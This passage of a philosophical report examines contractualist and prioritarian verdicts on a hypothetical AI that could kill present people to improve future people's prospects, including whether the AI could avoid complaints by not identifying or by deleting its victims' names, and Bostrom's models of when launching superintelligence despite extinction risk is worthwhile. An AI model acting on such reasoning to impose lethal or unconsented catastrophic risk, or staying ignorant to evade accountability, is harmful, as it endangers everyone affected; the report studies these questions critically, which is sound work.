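Climate change does not fit either pattern neatly. A commenter asked Fischer whether anyone would work on it under his view, since each contribution makes so little difference to any one person. Fischer replied that we may not owe it to anyone to address climate change if we could instead help starving children or people with serious preventable diseases. Another commenter added that the Against Malaria Foundation can use only a limited amount of money, so it would not absorb everyone's efforts.

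The ex post view can better answer the charge that it neglects future people, because the harms of climate change aren't all or nothing. If a policy will almost certainly prevent some deaths from heat or flooding, the people it saves have strong ex post claims, whoever they turn out to be. The charge is more serious for the ex ante view, and for either view when a danger is all or nothing.

A weak claim still matters when nothing opposes it. The same discussion includes an example of Parfit's in which a camper leaves broken glass in the woods and a child cuts her foot on it twenty years later. The chance that any particular child would step on the glass was tiny. Fischer replies that contractualists can still condemn the camper in any realistic case, because burying the glass wouldn't have significantly burdened anyone.

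Curran does not claim that her argument refutes longtermism. One could instead treat it as evidence against these limits on aggregation. She suggests that perhaps no theory can consistently protect individuals from large numbers of trivial claims and also let us prepare for catastrophes.

### The contractualist verdicts

In the test case, a future person's ex ante complaint is 0.00006 units if the AI holds back. The ex post complaint is the same, because future people will either all have good lives or all have neutral ones, and the AI changes the probability of good lives by one in a million. We can compare this with the last section's figures for the strongest complaint a present person has if the AI acts.

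| Version | Strongest present complaint, ex ante | Strongest present complaint, ex post | Ex ante verdict | Ex post verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-victims | 60 | 60 | forbidden | forbidden |
| Independent-risk | 0.0000075 | about 60 | not forbidden | forbidden |
| Shared-risk | 0.0000075 | 0.0000075 | not forbidden | not forbidden |

A named victim's complaint is a million times stronger than a future person's, but when the AI spreads the risk, a future person's complaint is eight times stronger than a present person's ex ante complaint. If only the size of complaints mattered, the AI would have to act in the second case, as it would on the ex post view in the shared-risk version.

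These ex post verdicts assume that we discount complaints for improbability. If we don't, some future person who would have only a neutral life has a complaint of 60, which ties with the complaints of present people who might die. Contractualists who let numbers break ties would then favour the far more numerous future people, even over the thousand named victims.

Unlike the utilitarian verdict, the results in the table don't depend on how many future people there are. The ex ante view forbids the AI from imposing a risk of more than one in a million on each present person, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, even if 10^15 people could benefit. But because numbers don't matter on this view, it also has a terrible result when only one future person could benefit. Her complaint of 0.00006 would still be stronger than any present person's, so the AI could kill about a thousand people to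 raise her chance of a good life by one in a million.

Partial aggregation avoids this. A present person's complaint is one-eighth as strong as hers, which is probably enough to make it relevant, and 8 billion such complaints easily outweigh one. But with 10^15 future people, partial aggregation protects present people less than strict contractualism does. For example, if a claim is relevant whenever it is at least a hundredth as strong as the opposing one, the AI could impose a one-in-10,000 risk of death on everyone alive, which amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

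Partial aggregation fully protects the known victims if we follow Curran's test of relevance, because you could not permissibly let a stranger die to keep a one-in-a-million improvement in your own chance of a good life. But if we judge relevance before discounting, or accept either kind of relevance, the future people's claims total 60 billion and the victims' only 60,000, so the AI must kill the victims.

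The ex post view's protection also depends on whether future people's fates are linked, which has little to do with the victims. Suppose instead that each future person independently gained an extra one-in-a-million chance of a good life. The act would then almost certainly give good lives to about a billion more people. On the ex post view, their claims would be as strong as the thousand victims' and far more numerous, so the AI should probably go ahead. The ex ante view would still forbid the act, because each future person's prospect would be the same as when their fates were linked.

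Evaluating acts together as a programme can also remove the protection. Suppose the AI could repeat the known-victims act 500,000 times, each time adding another one in a million to future people's chance of good lives. That chance would rise from one half to certainty, and 500 million named people would be sacrificed. Each future person would then have a claim of 30, which is surely relevant to a victim's claim of 60. A partial aggregationist who judged the programme as a whole would have to approve it, although she would condemn each act on its own. Without aggregation, the programme remains forbidden, because each victim's claim is stronger than any future person's.

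Curran thinks it would be impractical to run enough real long-term projects to make success nearly certain. That may be true of human institutions, but it isn't a moral reason against such a programme, and the partial aggregationist still has to say which acts should be evaluated together.

A future person could have a claim as strong as a named victim's if the alternative to a good life were bad enough. If an action improved her chances of the good life by one in a million, the alternative would have to be 60 million units worse. Rethink Priorities considers a similar case in which a misaligned AI might torture people for decades, and accepts that a small reduction in that risk could ground a stronger claim than a much larger reduction in someone's risk of death. It also suggests that contractualists may ignore extremely improbable harms, since it would be hard to tell a child with malaria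 that she had to wait because of such harms.

### What if future people have no claims yet?

In the variant of the test case, the future people exist only if the act succeeds, so if the AI holds back, none of them will exist to complain. If merely possible people have no claims, the AI must hold back in all three versions, because each present person has a complaint, though a tiny one of 0.0000075, and as with the broken glass, no one has a competing complaint.

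Heikkinen thinks it plausible that being brought into existence benefits a person, though less than escaping extreme poverty does. If so, possible people may have claims after all. If the benefit is counted as a full 60 for each of 10^15 particular people, each has a claim of 0.00006, as in the main case, and the verdicts are the same. A present person's complaint under the spread risk is an eighth of that claim, so if the benefit were less than 7.5, even the spread risk would not be justified on the ex ante view.

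Rethink Priorities reaches a more extreme result without denying that possible people have claims. It discounts each person's claim by her chance of existing, which is tiny. A man may produce 2 trillion sperm and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so even for one couple there are about 7 × 10^17 possible combinations. This discount reduces a future person's claim from 0.00006 to about 10^−22. Any chance of existing below one in eight makes her claim weaker than a present person's in the spread-risk versions, so the ex ante view would forbid the act in every version.

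This doesn't seem to apply to the main case, where the same 10^15 future people will certainly exist whatever the AI does, and the act will improve the prospects of every one of them. We don't know their genetic identities, so from our point of view each possible person has almost no chance of being one of them, but it seems wrong to weaken their claims for that reason.

A commenter raises the related objection that we don't divide your claims among the countless slightly different people you might become by next year. Fischer replies that you remain the same person through such changes, whereas different combinations of sperm and egg produce different people. This reply answers the analogy but doesn't settle whether a claim belongs to each genetically possible person or to whoever will actually exist. Heikkinen raises the same question about efforts to make the future better and leaves it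 open.

Real acts that shape the distant future usually also change who is born, which creates Parfit's *non-identity problem*. If a policy leads to different people with better lives, nobody who would have lived otherwise is better off because of it. A contractualist who accepts only complaints about being made worse off would find no complaint from future people against doing nothing, even if just as many people would exist either way. Curran sets this problem aside because she thinks future people's claims are usually too weak even without it. That weakness protects the named victims in the test case, but not people who share the risk, because their own complaints are weaker still.

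### If killing is worse than failing to help

Unlike Arthur, the AI would cause the deaths itself. Many people think causing a harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent one, and Rethink Priorities makes a similar remark about the football case. We could represent this by giving extra weight to the complaints of the people the AI puts at risk.

Without aggregation, a weight of more than eight changes the verdict on the spread risk. With a weight of ten, a present person's complaint becomes 0.000075, more than a future person's 0.00006. The act is then forbidden in all three versions on both the ex ante and the ex post view. The protection is still limited, because the AI could spread up to 800 expected deaths over everyone alive, down from 8,000 without the weight, and a larger improvement in future people's chances would raise that limit again.

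Under partial aggregation, giving present people's claims ten times the weight does not protect them on the ex ante view when the risk is spread among them. Future people's claims are still strong enough to be relevant, and they total 100,000 times the weighted claims of present people. If a claim is relevant when it is at least a hundredth as strong as the claim it competes with, each present person's claim would need a weight of more than 800 to make future people's claims irrelevant.

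An absolute rule against exposing anyone to a risk of death for the benefit of others would protect present people regardless of the numbers involved, but it would also forbid the flight path over the island and most ordinary air travel. A rule that forbids killing only when the victims are known in advance would allow both, but it would add nothing to what contractualists already say about the thousand named victims, and it would not protect anyone in the other two versions.

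## Why should it matter whether the victims can be named?

On the ex ante view, the AI may not kill a thousand named people for the sake of the future, but it may impose a risk on everyone that will kill about a thousand. The named people are *identified victims*, and those killed by the shared risk are *statistical victims*. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced this contrast in 1968. He thought a great many people would send small donations to keep a six-year-old girl alive until Christmas, but few would care if hospitals got worse without a sales tax and slightly more patients died.

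A victim can be identified even if nobody knows their name. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012) gives the example of a man lying injured in a wrecked car on a particular street corner. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki 2018) distinguishes several ways a victim can be unidentified. We may learn who the victim was only afterwards, we may never learn because we lack the technology to find out, or there may be no fact about who it was. The last may be true after a large population is vaccinated, when we can't say who would have died without the vaccine.

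### What experiments can and can't show

Żuradzki describes experiments in which people gave more when the organisers had already chosen the recipients than when the organisers would choose them later. In both cases, the participants knew nothing personal about the recipients and knew that they never would. Psychologists call this preference the *identifiable victim effect*. They disagree about how large and reliable it is, and its cause is unclear. People may give more because the recipient has been identified, or because she is one person rather than part of a group.

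Even a large effect wouldn't show whether the preference is justified, since the preference could be a bias or a response to a good reason. If the effect were tiny, Frick could still be right that identified victims have stronger complaints. People also punish identified offenders more severely than unidentified ones who committed the same offence, which hardly shows that identified offenders deserve more punishment. Żuradzki knew of no experiment that distinguished victims we lack the means to identify from cases in which there is no fact about who the victims are, though some of the philosophical arguments depend on this difference.

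In a debate about AIDS in Africa, some argued for spending a limited budget on prevention because it would save more lives. Others, including Frick, replied that people already ill had a stronger claim, partly because they were identified.

### A justification for each person

The main argument for treating the two kinds of victim differently is Frick's point about Clara, that we can justify a small risk to someone by showing that it improves her own prospects. The philosopher Caspar Hare, not to be confused with R. M. Hare, extends this to groups. As Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues:

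1. When we deal with one person, we may do what is best for her in expectation.
2. Many dealings with individuals can together make up a dealing with a group.
3. So we may do what is best in expectation for everyone in the group, even if ex post egalitarians and prioritarians would object.

This is a strong argument for a vaccine that improves every child's prospects. Like Frick's argument, it doesn't help the AI in the test case, because present people gain nothing from the risk.

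Steuwer's roulette wheel, which kills one random Californian to save Bob Johnson's leg, also benefits none of the people it puts at risk. Steuwer offers the person it kills a different justification. Before the wheel spun, she faced only a tiny risk, and she would not have been allowed to make Bob lose his leg to avoid it. She therefore can't complain that an impartial government didn't avoid it on her behalf.

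The AI could try a similar argument on a present person in the independent-risk version. Her expected loss is an eighth of what a future person would miss out on if the AI held back, so she could refuse the risk only if she is allowed to give her own interests more than eight times the weight of a stranger's. Many people would say she is, at least when the stranger is asking her to risk her life.

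Another argument is about whom we wrong. If you feed someone contaminated meat, you wrong that particular person, but in other cases there may be no such person. *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare 2012) discusses whether people who don't give to charity can console themselves with the thought that nobody is worse off because of it.

Steuwer uses a related point from Hare. Suppose the government sacrifices Bob's leg and never spins the wheel. If the wheel was truly random, there is probably no fact about whom it would have killed. Bob might reasonably ask for whose sake he lost his leg, and no one could name a particular person.

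That is awkward for anyone who thinks the wheel's victim has a full complaint, but it applies only if the wheel doesn't spin. If the AI performs the independent-risk act, about a thousand particular people will die, and each will be worse off because of what it did.

### Someone will die either way

On the opposing view, who the victim is makes no moral difference, so not knowing who she is shouldn't weaken her complaint. Otsuka argues in *Risking Life and Limb* that we should discount a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, rather than by each individual's chance of being that person. In the independent-risk version, the complaint then keeps nearly all of its strength.

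Otsuka holds that this is so even if the risk is truly random, and even if there is no fact about who the victim would have been. He thinks that even when we also don't know how many people will be harmed, we should prevent the greatest expected harm instead of favouring identified victims. All three versions of the test case have the same expected number of deaths, so this rule would give the named thousand no special protection. It wouldn't necessarily favour present people either, because future people's expected losses, added up in the same way, are a million times larger than theirs. An opponent of the sacrifice would therefore also need some limit on aggregation.

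Steuwer objects that the chance of someone being harmed depends on how many people a single decision covers. Suppose every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted water unless the authorities add a chemical to it. The chemical gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million chance of dying. If California decides for all 40 million residents, there is a 63% chance that somebody dies, so the complaint against the chemical is very strong. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance is only about 1%, and the complaint may be weaker than one person's complaint about losing a finger.

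Every county could then use the chemical, although the state could not, and each Californian would face the same risk in both cases. Steuwer asks whom the state would be wronging if none of the counties wronged anyone. One could reply that we should judge the counties' decisions together, but that requires a rule for deciding which acts belong together, and we found no clear one in the last section.

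Francis rejects both positions. He thinks the ex ante view gives identified victims implausibly high priority, and the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons.

Steuwer instead distinguishes *doomed* victims, whose fate is settled before we act, from *luckless* ones, whom chance selects afterwards. He illustrates this with a Second World War story that its source, Anatol Rapoport, couldn't vouch for. Pilots at an air base had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under another plan, half of them would have carried more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed safe. This would have cut expected deaths from three-quarters of the pilots to half, but it would have doomed particular men, and it was rejected.

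Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if all the pilots took off without knowing which planes carried the bombs. If he is right, hiding the victims' identities does nothing to justify killing them. The example is not a clean test, however, because people may object instead to the commanders sending those pilots to their deaths. Steuwer answers that he would feel the same if saboteurs had caused the fuel shortage and the commanders could call the planes back.

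### One person with two prospects

So far this report has described the victim by name, as "the Californian with the genetic weakness", and as whoever ends up dying. The philosopher Anna Mahtani argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that ex ante Pareto is incompletely defined, because it refers to people's prospects without specifying how to describe the people, and a person's prospect can depend on the description. The problem goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. The ancient Greeks called the planet Venus "Hesperus" in the evening and "Phosphorus" in the morning. Since they didn't know these were the same object, they could believe something about Hesperus without believing it about Phosphorus.

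In Mahtani's example, a doctor named Penelope expects two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of medicine. Reception tells her that Ms Smith has arrived and that Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows these are her two patients but thinks Ms Smith is equally likely to be Alice or Belinda. A full dose gives a patient a well-being of 10, half a dose gives 4, and no medicine gives 0. Penelope can give the whole dose to Ms Smith or give each patient half.

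| Patient | Whole dose, if Ms Smith is Alice | Whole dose, if Ms Smith is Belinda | Prospect with whole dose | Prospect with split dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Belinda | 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Ms Smith | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Ms Jones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Giving the whole dose to the first arrival is better for both Alice and Belinda. It is also better for Ms Smith and worse for Ms Jones. But these are the same two women, so ex ante Pareto gives no definite answer until we say how it should treat these rival descriptions. Mahtani considers two ways of completing the principle:

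- **The subvaluationist reading.** An option is better for everyone if it is better under at least one way of describing them all.
- **The supervaluationist reading.** An option is better for everyone only if it is better under every way of describing them all.

Giving away the whole dose passes the first test and fails the second. Mahtani defends the second reading, because the first almost always gives the same answers as utilitarianism. Suppose a policy gives six people well-being of 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 12. Someone has rolled a die that we can't see, and we use the result to put the six people in a random order. The person in each place then has an expected well-being of 2. A policy with a higher total would give the person in each place more than 2, so it would be better for everyone, at least under these descriptions.

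The same trick works in the test case. Suppose the AI describes all present and future people by their places in a random order it hasn't seen. Even in the known-victims version, the act raises the expected well-being of the person in each place by about 0.00006, so on the first reading, killing a thousand named people is better for everyone.

This resembles Harsanyi's impartial observer, but Harsanyi has to explain why a choice made in ignorance of who we are should bind us. Mahtani points out that nobody here has to imagine such ignorance, because the random descriptions already apply to real people and the first reading allows any descriptions we like.

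The second reading avoids this result, but it makes the principle much weaker. Suppose Neil's well-being will be 15 whatever happens, while Martha can have 4 for certain or gamble on a coin toss that gives her 9 on heads and 0 on tails. The gamble raises Martha's expected well-being from 4 to 4.5. But it lowers expected well-being from 9.5 to 7.5 for the person described as "Neil if the coin lands heads and Martha if it lands tails", so under that description it isn't better for everyone.

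Mahtani welcomes this because it answers the objection that egalitarians and prioritarians may refuse such gambles. It would also let Fleurbaey reject the requirement that led him back to a weighted sum, namely that groups may take risks affecting only themselves. But the principle still applies when everyone is in the same situation, and prioritarians can still violate it.

If the coin has already landed, "Neil if heads and Martha if tails" picks out a real person whom we may need to worry about. Someone who had seen the coin could show us photographs of them and tell us so much about them that we would know them better than we know Martha. We could even give them a name. Mahtani concludes that we have no good reason to exclude such descriptions. She also rejects choosing one special set of descriptions, because that would be a further moral choice that neither of her readings requires.

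She notes that the problem also affects views based on competing claims. If every description can ground a complaint, then in the independent-risk version "the first person the act kills" has a complaint of nearly 60, and the ex ante view becomes as strict as the ex post one. Frick therefore needs to explain why this description can't ground a complaint.

Steuwer can explain this because he uses real chances and allows only descriptions that already pick out a particular person before the act. If Ms Smith is in fact Alice, Alice's real chance of getting the dose is the same as Ms Smith's, whatever Penelope believes. But Penelope can't work out that chance from what she knows, so a view that avoids the puzzle this way is harder to apply.

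### What happens when an AI learns more?

*Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis* explains that whether lives are statistical or identified depends partly on what the decision-maker knows about differences in risk. Fewer victims would therefore be statistical for an AI that is good at predicting what will happen to individuals than for a human official.

Suppose the AI is considering releasing a chemical that will kill about a thousand people with an unknown genetic weakness. At first it knows nothing about who they are. Then it learns that they are all among the 800 million people with a certain genetic marker. Finally it learns their names. If the AI holds back, a future person's complaint is 0.00006 at all three stages.

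| What the AI knows | People who might die | Complaint of each | Ex ante verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | 8 billion | 0.0000075 | not forbidden |
| The victims carry the marker | 800 million | 0.000075 | forbidden |
| The victims' names | about 1,000 | 60 | forbidden |

The same people die in every row, and the benefit to future people is the same. The verdict changes long before the AI can name anyone. It changes once the AI can narrow the possible victims to fewer than a billion, because each of them then faces a risk greater than one in a million.

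Ex ante prioritarianism can also give a different verdict once the AI learns the victims' names, as it did in the earlier case where the AI drew its thousand victims by lot for a much smaller future gain. Utilitarianism gives the same verdict whether or not the AI knows the names, and so does an ex post view based only on how people end up.

### Could the AI avoid complaints by not finding out?

Suppose a free test would tell the AI who has the genetic weakness. If it runs the test, it will have to hold back, and each future person will lose a prospect worth 0.00006. If it doesn't run the test, it may release the chemical, with an expected loss of 0.0000075 for each present person. The strongest complaint is therefore against running the test. Comparing prospects in this way allows the AI to remain ignorant, and even seems to require it.

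An AI that already had the victims' names might even have a reason to delete those names. It would then do deliberately what the computer failure did by accident in Rüger's vaccine case.

Frick can block this with a condition that, as Steuwer reports it, lets us treat the victims as statistical only if identifying them would be impossible or too burdensome. With a free test, identifying them is neither, so the AI would have to treat the victims as identified whether or not it ran the test. The condition is sensible, but it doesn't follow from comparing people's prospects, because present people's complaints about skipping the test are so weak. Frick could defend it by saying that we can't claim to have justified an act to someone if we deliberately avoided finding out what it would do to her.

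The condition would make the AI's obligations depend on its abilities. A human official who couldn't identify the victims might be allowed to release the chemical, while an AI that could easily identify them would not be. A defender of the ex ante view can accept this, because what we can justify to people depends on the evidence we have or could reasonably get. A doctor with a patient's test results, for example, may have to choose a different treatment from a doctor without them.

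That seems right when the evidence shows that a treatment will harm the patient. It is less convincing here, because the AI knew from the beginning that about a thousand people would die. Mahtani considers a similar proposal to apply ex ante Pareto to the descriptions the decision-maker has the most information about. She rejects it as capricious and open to manipulation, since learning an irrelevant fact about someone could change what the principle forbids.

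Steuwer's view gives the AI no reason to avoid the test, since people with the genetic weakness have full complaints whether or not the AI knows who they are. If the deaths depended on truly random events, no test could find the victims in advance. But the AI would need to know which kind of case it faced. Steuwer thinks we often have some evidence about this, even when we can't be certain.

As prediction improves, Frick's condition also threatens the ex ante view's main advantage, that it permits useful activities such as air travel. If an AI could predict whom a falling aircraft part would hit, that person would have a full complaint against the flight. In practice, better information would often remove the conflict because the AI could usually warn her or change the route, but it has no such option in the test case.

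Better information about individuals makes no difference to the shared-risk version. Because everyone would live or die together, no genetic marker or other personal detail could show that one present person was in more danger than another. Each person's complaint would still be only 0.0000075, so an AI required to spare any victims it could identify would still be allowed to take a 1 in 8 million chance of killing everyone alive.

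## Can a gamble improve every present person's prospects and still be wrong?

In the test case, present people bear the risk while future people get the benefit. But the people an AI project puts at risk might also gain from it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence (roughly, an AI far more capable than any human) would be best for people now alive. He leaves future generations out of the calculation.

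Critics of the AI industry often compare such a launch to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and without radical advances in medicine nearly everyone alive today will die within a century.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching.

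1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left.
2. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, people live for another 1,400 years on average.
3. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

If *x* is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

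(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds as long as *x* is below about 97.1%. At a risk of exactly 97%, the average person can expect 42 more years instead of 40. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. It depends heavily on how much longer people would live, however. If success gave them only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

These figures are averages, and an average can rise while some people's prospects get worse. Suppose the youngest children can expect another 80 years. A 97% risk would cut that to 42, so ex ante Pareto doesn't favour the launch. Every present person's prospects would improve only if the risk were below about 94%.

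### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom's other models allow people to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Each year of waiting reduces the risk of a failed launch, but about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. If m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400) and r the rate at which the risk of failure declines, life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when that risk has fallen to

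(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Under the formula, the best delay is 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. If the risk halved every year, the best delay would be 3.9 years, because most of the safety gains would come quickly. If it fell by only a hundredth each year, it would be best to launch at once, since waiting would reduce it so little.

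The table below adds Bostrom's further assumptions one at a time. The delays are his, and the other columns follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
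| Life after success is also twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting makes the largest difference because most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future. To account for diminishing value, Bostrom raises each person's discounted total to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. This makes people more cautious, but they would still accept a one-in-five risk that everyone dies.

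In a more elaborate model, safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it. Suppose the system is five years away, and the risk from launching it would be 20% today and falls by 10% a year until the system is ready. If developers can't finish sooner, the best pause is 3.6 months. If they can choose how fast to go, they should build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

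Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off shortens the delays further. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many won't live long enough to benefit from a later one. He doesn't calculate how much shorter the delays become, and whether they shorten at all depends on who counts as worse off. If 70 years make a full life and further years add little, the young have the most to lose, and the best delay becomes significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people value extra years less in old age because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might remove.

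Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the date of a launch, and a badly designed pause might move the work to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban. He also sets aside considerations he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds.

### Does anyone have a complaint?

Suppose the choice is now or never and the risk is 90%. Launching gives everyone an expected 140 years, more than anyone can expect otherwise. If only present people count and years of life measure well-being, ex ante Pareto requires the launch. Ex ante contractualism also permits it, because nobody's prospect gets worse. As with Clara's vaccine, the developer could tell each person that launching was the best choice for that person's own sake. The only complaints are against not launching, and someone who is about to die has the strongest one.

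The contractualist may even have to launch sooner than someone who adds up life expectancy. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting 9.4 years raises average life expectancy from 700 to about 910 years. But a patient with only weeks to live would lose an expected 700 years from the delay, assuming that a successful launch would cure her at once. A healthy 20-year-old would lose about 440 expected years from an immediate launch. The patient has the larger complaint, so a contractualist who compares complaints one at a time would launch immediately and accept an even chance that everyone dies.

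One could object that years of life are a poor measure of well-being. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. If we take the square root of remaining years, the launch is better when

(1 − *x*) × √1,400 > √40,

which lowers the acceptable risk to about 83%.

The square root in this calculation could mean two things. It may describe how much extra years are worth to the person who lives them. The ex ante evaluator should then use it too, and a risk above 83% would worsen the prospects of people with an average number of years left. Alternatively, years may measure well-being correctly, and the square root may express priority for people who have little. An ex ante prioritarian then applies it to the expected 42 years and still accepts a 97% risk, while an ex post prioritarian applies it to the possible results of 0 and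 1,400 years and accepts a risk of at most 83%.

Neither reading supports the much lower risk limits many people would want. Someone with 40 years left who refuses any risk above 1% must think those years are worth at least 99% as much as 1,400 years. That isn't absurd if a normal lifespan contains nearly everything she wants from life. But if she would gladly take a safe treatment to live for centuries, her refusal is hard to explain unless she cares about something besides her own lifespan.

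### A chance that everyone dies, or certain death for most people

A footnote in Bostrom's paper, number 21, makes the model look much worse. He explains there that we could take the risk in his formulas to be the "expected fraction of the human population that dies" when someone launches superintelligence. On that reading, two very different gambles score the same:

- **Shared fate.** There is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for another 1,400 years.
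- **Certain deaths.** A lottery selects 97% of people, about 7.8 billion, who die for certain. The other 240 million live for another 1,400 years.

Each person has the same prospect in both cases, an expected 42 years. Many people would find the second monstrous, and if the model doesn't distinguish between the two, passing its test is a poor defence of the first.

A defender of the model could reply that the 97% limit only marks where life expectancy stops rising, and that launching at such a risk might still be wrong for other reasons. Killing people selected by lottery could also be worse than allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. This seems right, but a defender who says it concedes that a better prospect for each person doesn't settle whether the launch is permissible.

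The defender could also point out that the lottery leaves people extremely unequal, which some ex post views take into account. In the table, everyone has 40 years left if nobody acts, and every row except the first uses the square root.

| Method | No launch | Shared fate | Certain deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years | 40 | 42 | 42 |
| Ex ante prioritarianism, before the lottery | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.48 |
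| Ex post prioritarianism | 6.32 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Fleurbaey's equally-distributed equivalent | 40 | 42 | 1.26 |

Ex post prioritarianism rejects both gambles, but it can't explain why the second seems worse. Fleurbaey's rule accepts the shared gamble and rejects the certain deaths.

But with the square root, Fleurbaey's rule still allows far too many deaths. It would favour the lottery even if 80% of people died, because the result would be as good as everyone having 56 years instead of 40. It forbids the lottery only when more than about 83% would die. A sharper curve would lower that limit, and leximin would forbid the lottery if it killed even one person. But leximin would still accept the shared gamble, because the gamble raises the expected level of the worst-off person from 40 to 42.

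Contractualists who judge complaints ex post would permit the certain deaths if they measured a complaint only by what someone stands to lose. Each victim loses 40 years, while each survivor would miss out on 1,360 years if nobody acted. The survivors' complaints are therefore 34 times stronger, and the killing is permissible even if the victims' names are known in advance. In the test case, the victims had strong complaints because the AI could do so little for each future person, whereas here each survivor gains an enormous amount.

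To forbid the killing, a contractualist has to add something, such as much greater weight for complaints about being killed or a rule against killing people for others' benefit. She could also follow Scanlon's early suggestion that people may reject a principle because of how badly off it leaves them. That protects the victims if everyone would otherwise have 40 years left to live. But in reality, some people are about to die anyway, and they could raise the same objection to not launching. The contractualist might answer that we should compare whole lives, in which case a child killed at five is much worse off than someone who dies at ninety.

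Steuwer's way of discounting ex post complaints gives nearly equal figures for the shared gamble. The complaint against launching is 97% of 40 years, or 38.8 years, and the complaint against holding back is 3% of 1,360 years, or 40.8 years, so the launch is barely permissible. Without discounting, 1,360 years would outweigh 40 no matter how small the chance of success.

### Children and the survival of humanity

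The lottery also leaves 240 million people who can have children, while the shared gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations therefore has a reason to think that the shared gamble has worse expected results, although the lottery looks more obviously wrong. One can still say that the lottery is a worse thing to do to people, but one can't defend the shared gamble by claiming that it leads to better results.

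A commenter on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. A calculation of their own years of life omits all of this, even if it adjusts for quality. A gamble might therefore improve their prospects as Bostrom measures them and still make them less likely to get what they want.

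Bostrom replies that the paper does discuss concern for relatives. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, so the two might roughly cancel out. This is reasonable for relatives now alive, but it doesn't cover children not yet born, and extinction would deprive many present people of the descendants they hope to have.

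He agrees that people also want the world not to end, but says this belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he has left for possible future work. He thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and points out that most technology is already a black box to most of its users.

A small concern for humanity's survival can make a large difference to Bostrom's results. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. According to his formula, launching after 9.4 years is best for present people and gives them a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait about ten years longer. The chance that everyone dies would fall from about 19% to 6%, and their life expectancy would still be about 820 years.

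Another commenter argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Earlier generations had no realistic chance of living 1,400 years, but the model implies that any generation with a 3% chance should have taken it, even if failure meant nobody would come after them. For someone who thinks it matters that we exist, this is a serious objection to counting only the people alive at the time.

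Bostrom answers that he doesn't consider this the correct moral view, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament", and that working out what each part implies is useful. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks the paper's statement that it covers only existing people works as a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste without defending the recommendation. He argues that Bostrom should take responsibility for studying existing people's interests first and postponing the analysis that includes future generations.

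That analysis might still allow some risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. But he also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks. Making AI safer might not reduce the overall danger, because such actors could respond by launching sooner.

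### Has anyone asked them?

The surgery comparison leaves out consent, which doctors consider essential. A patient can refuse an operation even if it would improve her prospects, and her refusal affects only her own treatment, whereas nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers with a taxi driver. You are in the back seat with your family when a bridge ahead starts to rise. The driver asks whether you want him to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. By contrast, Häggström observed just before OpenAI released GPT-5, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked hardly any of the 8 billion people whose lives he might be risking.

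Saving five minutes is a trivial benefit, so the example doesn't show that people would refuse a chance of 1,400 years. Häggström says that a new AI model might do far more good than saving five minutes. But his point about permission doesn't depend on the size of the benefit. The driver would need to ask permission even if he were taking the family to hospital.

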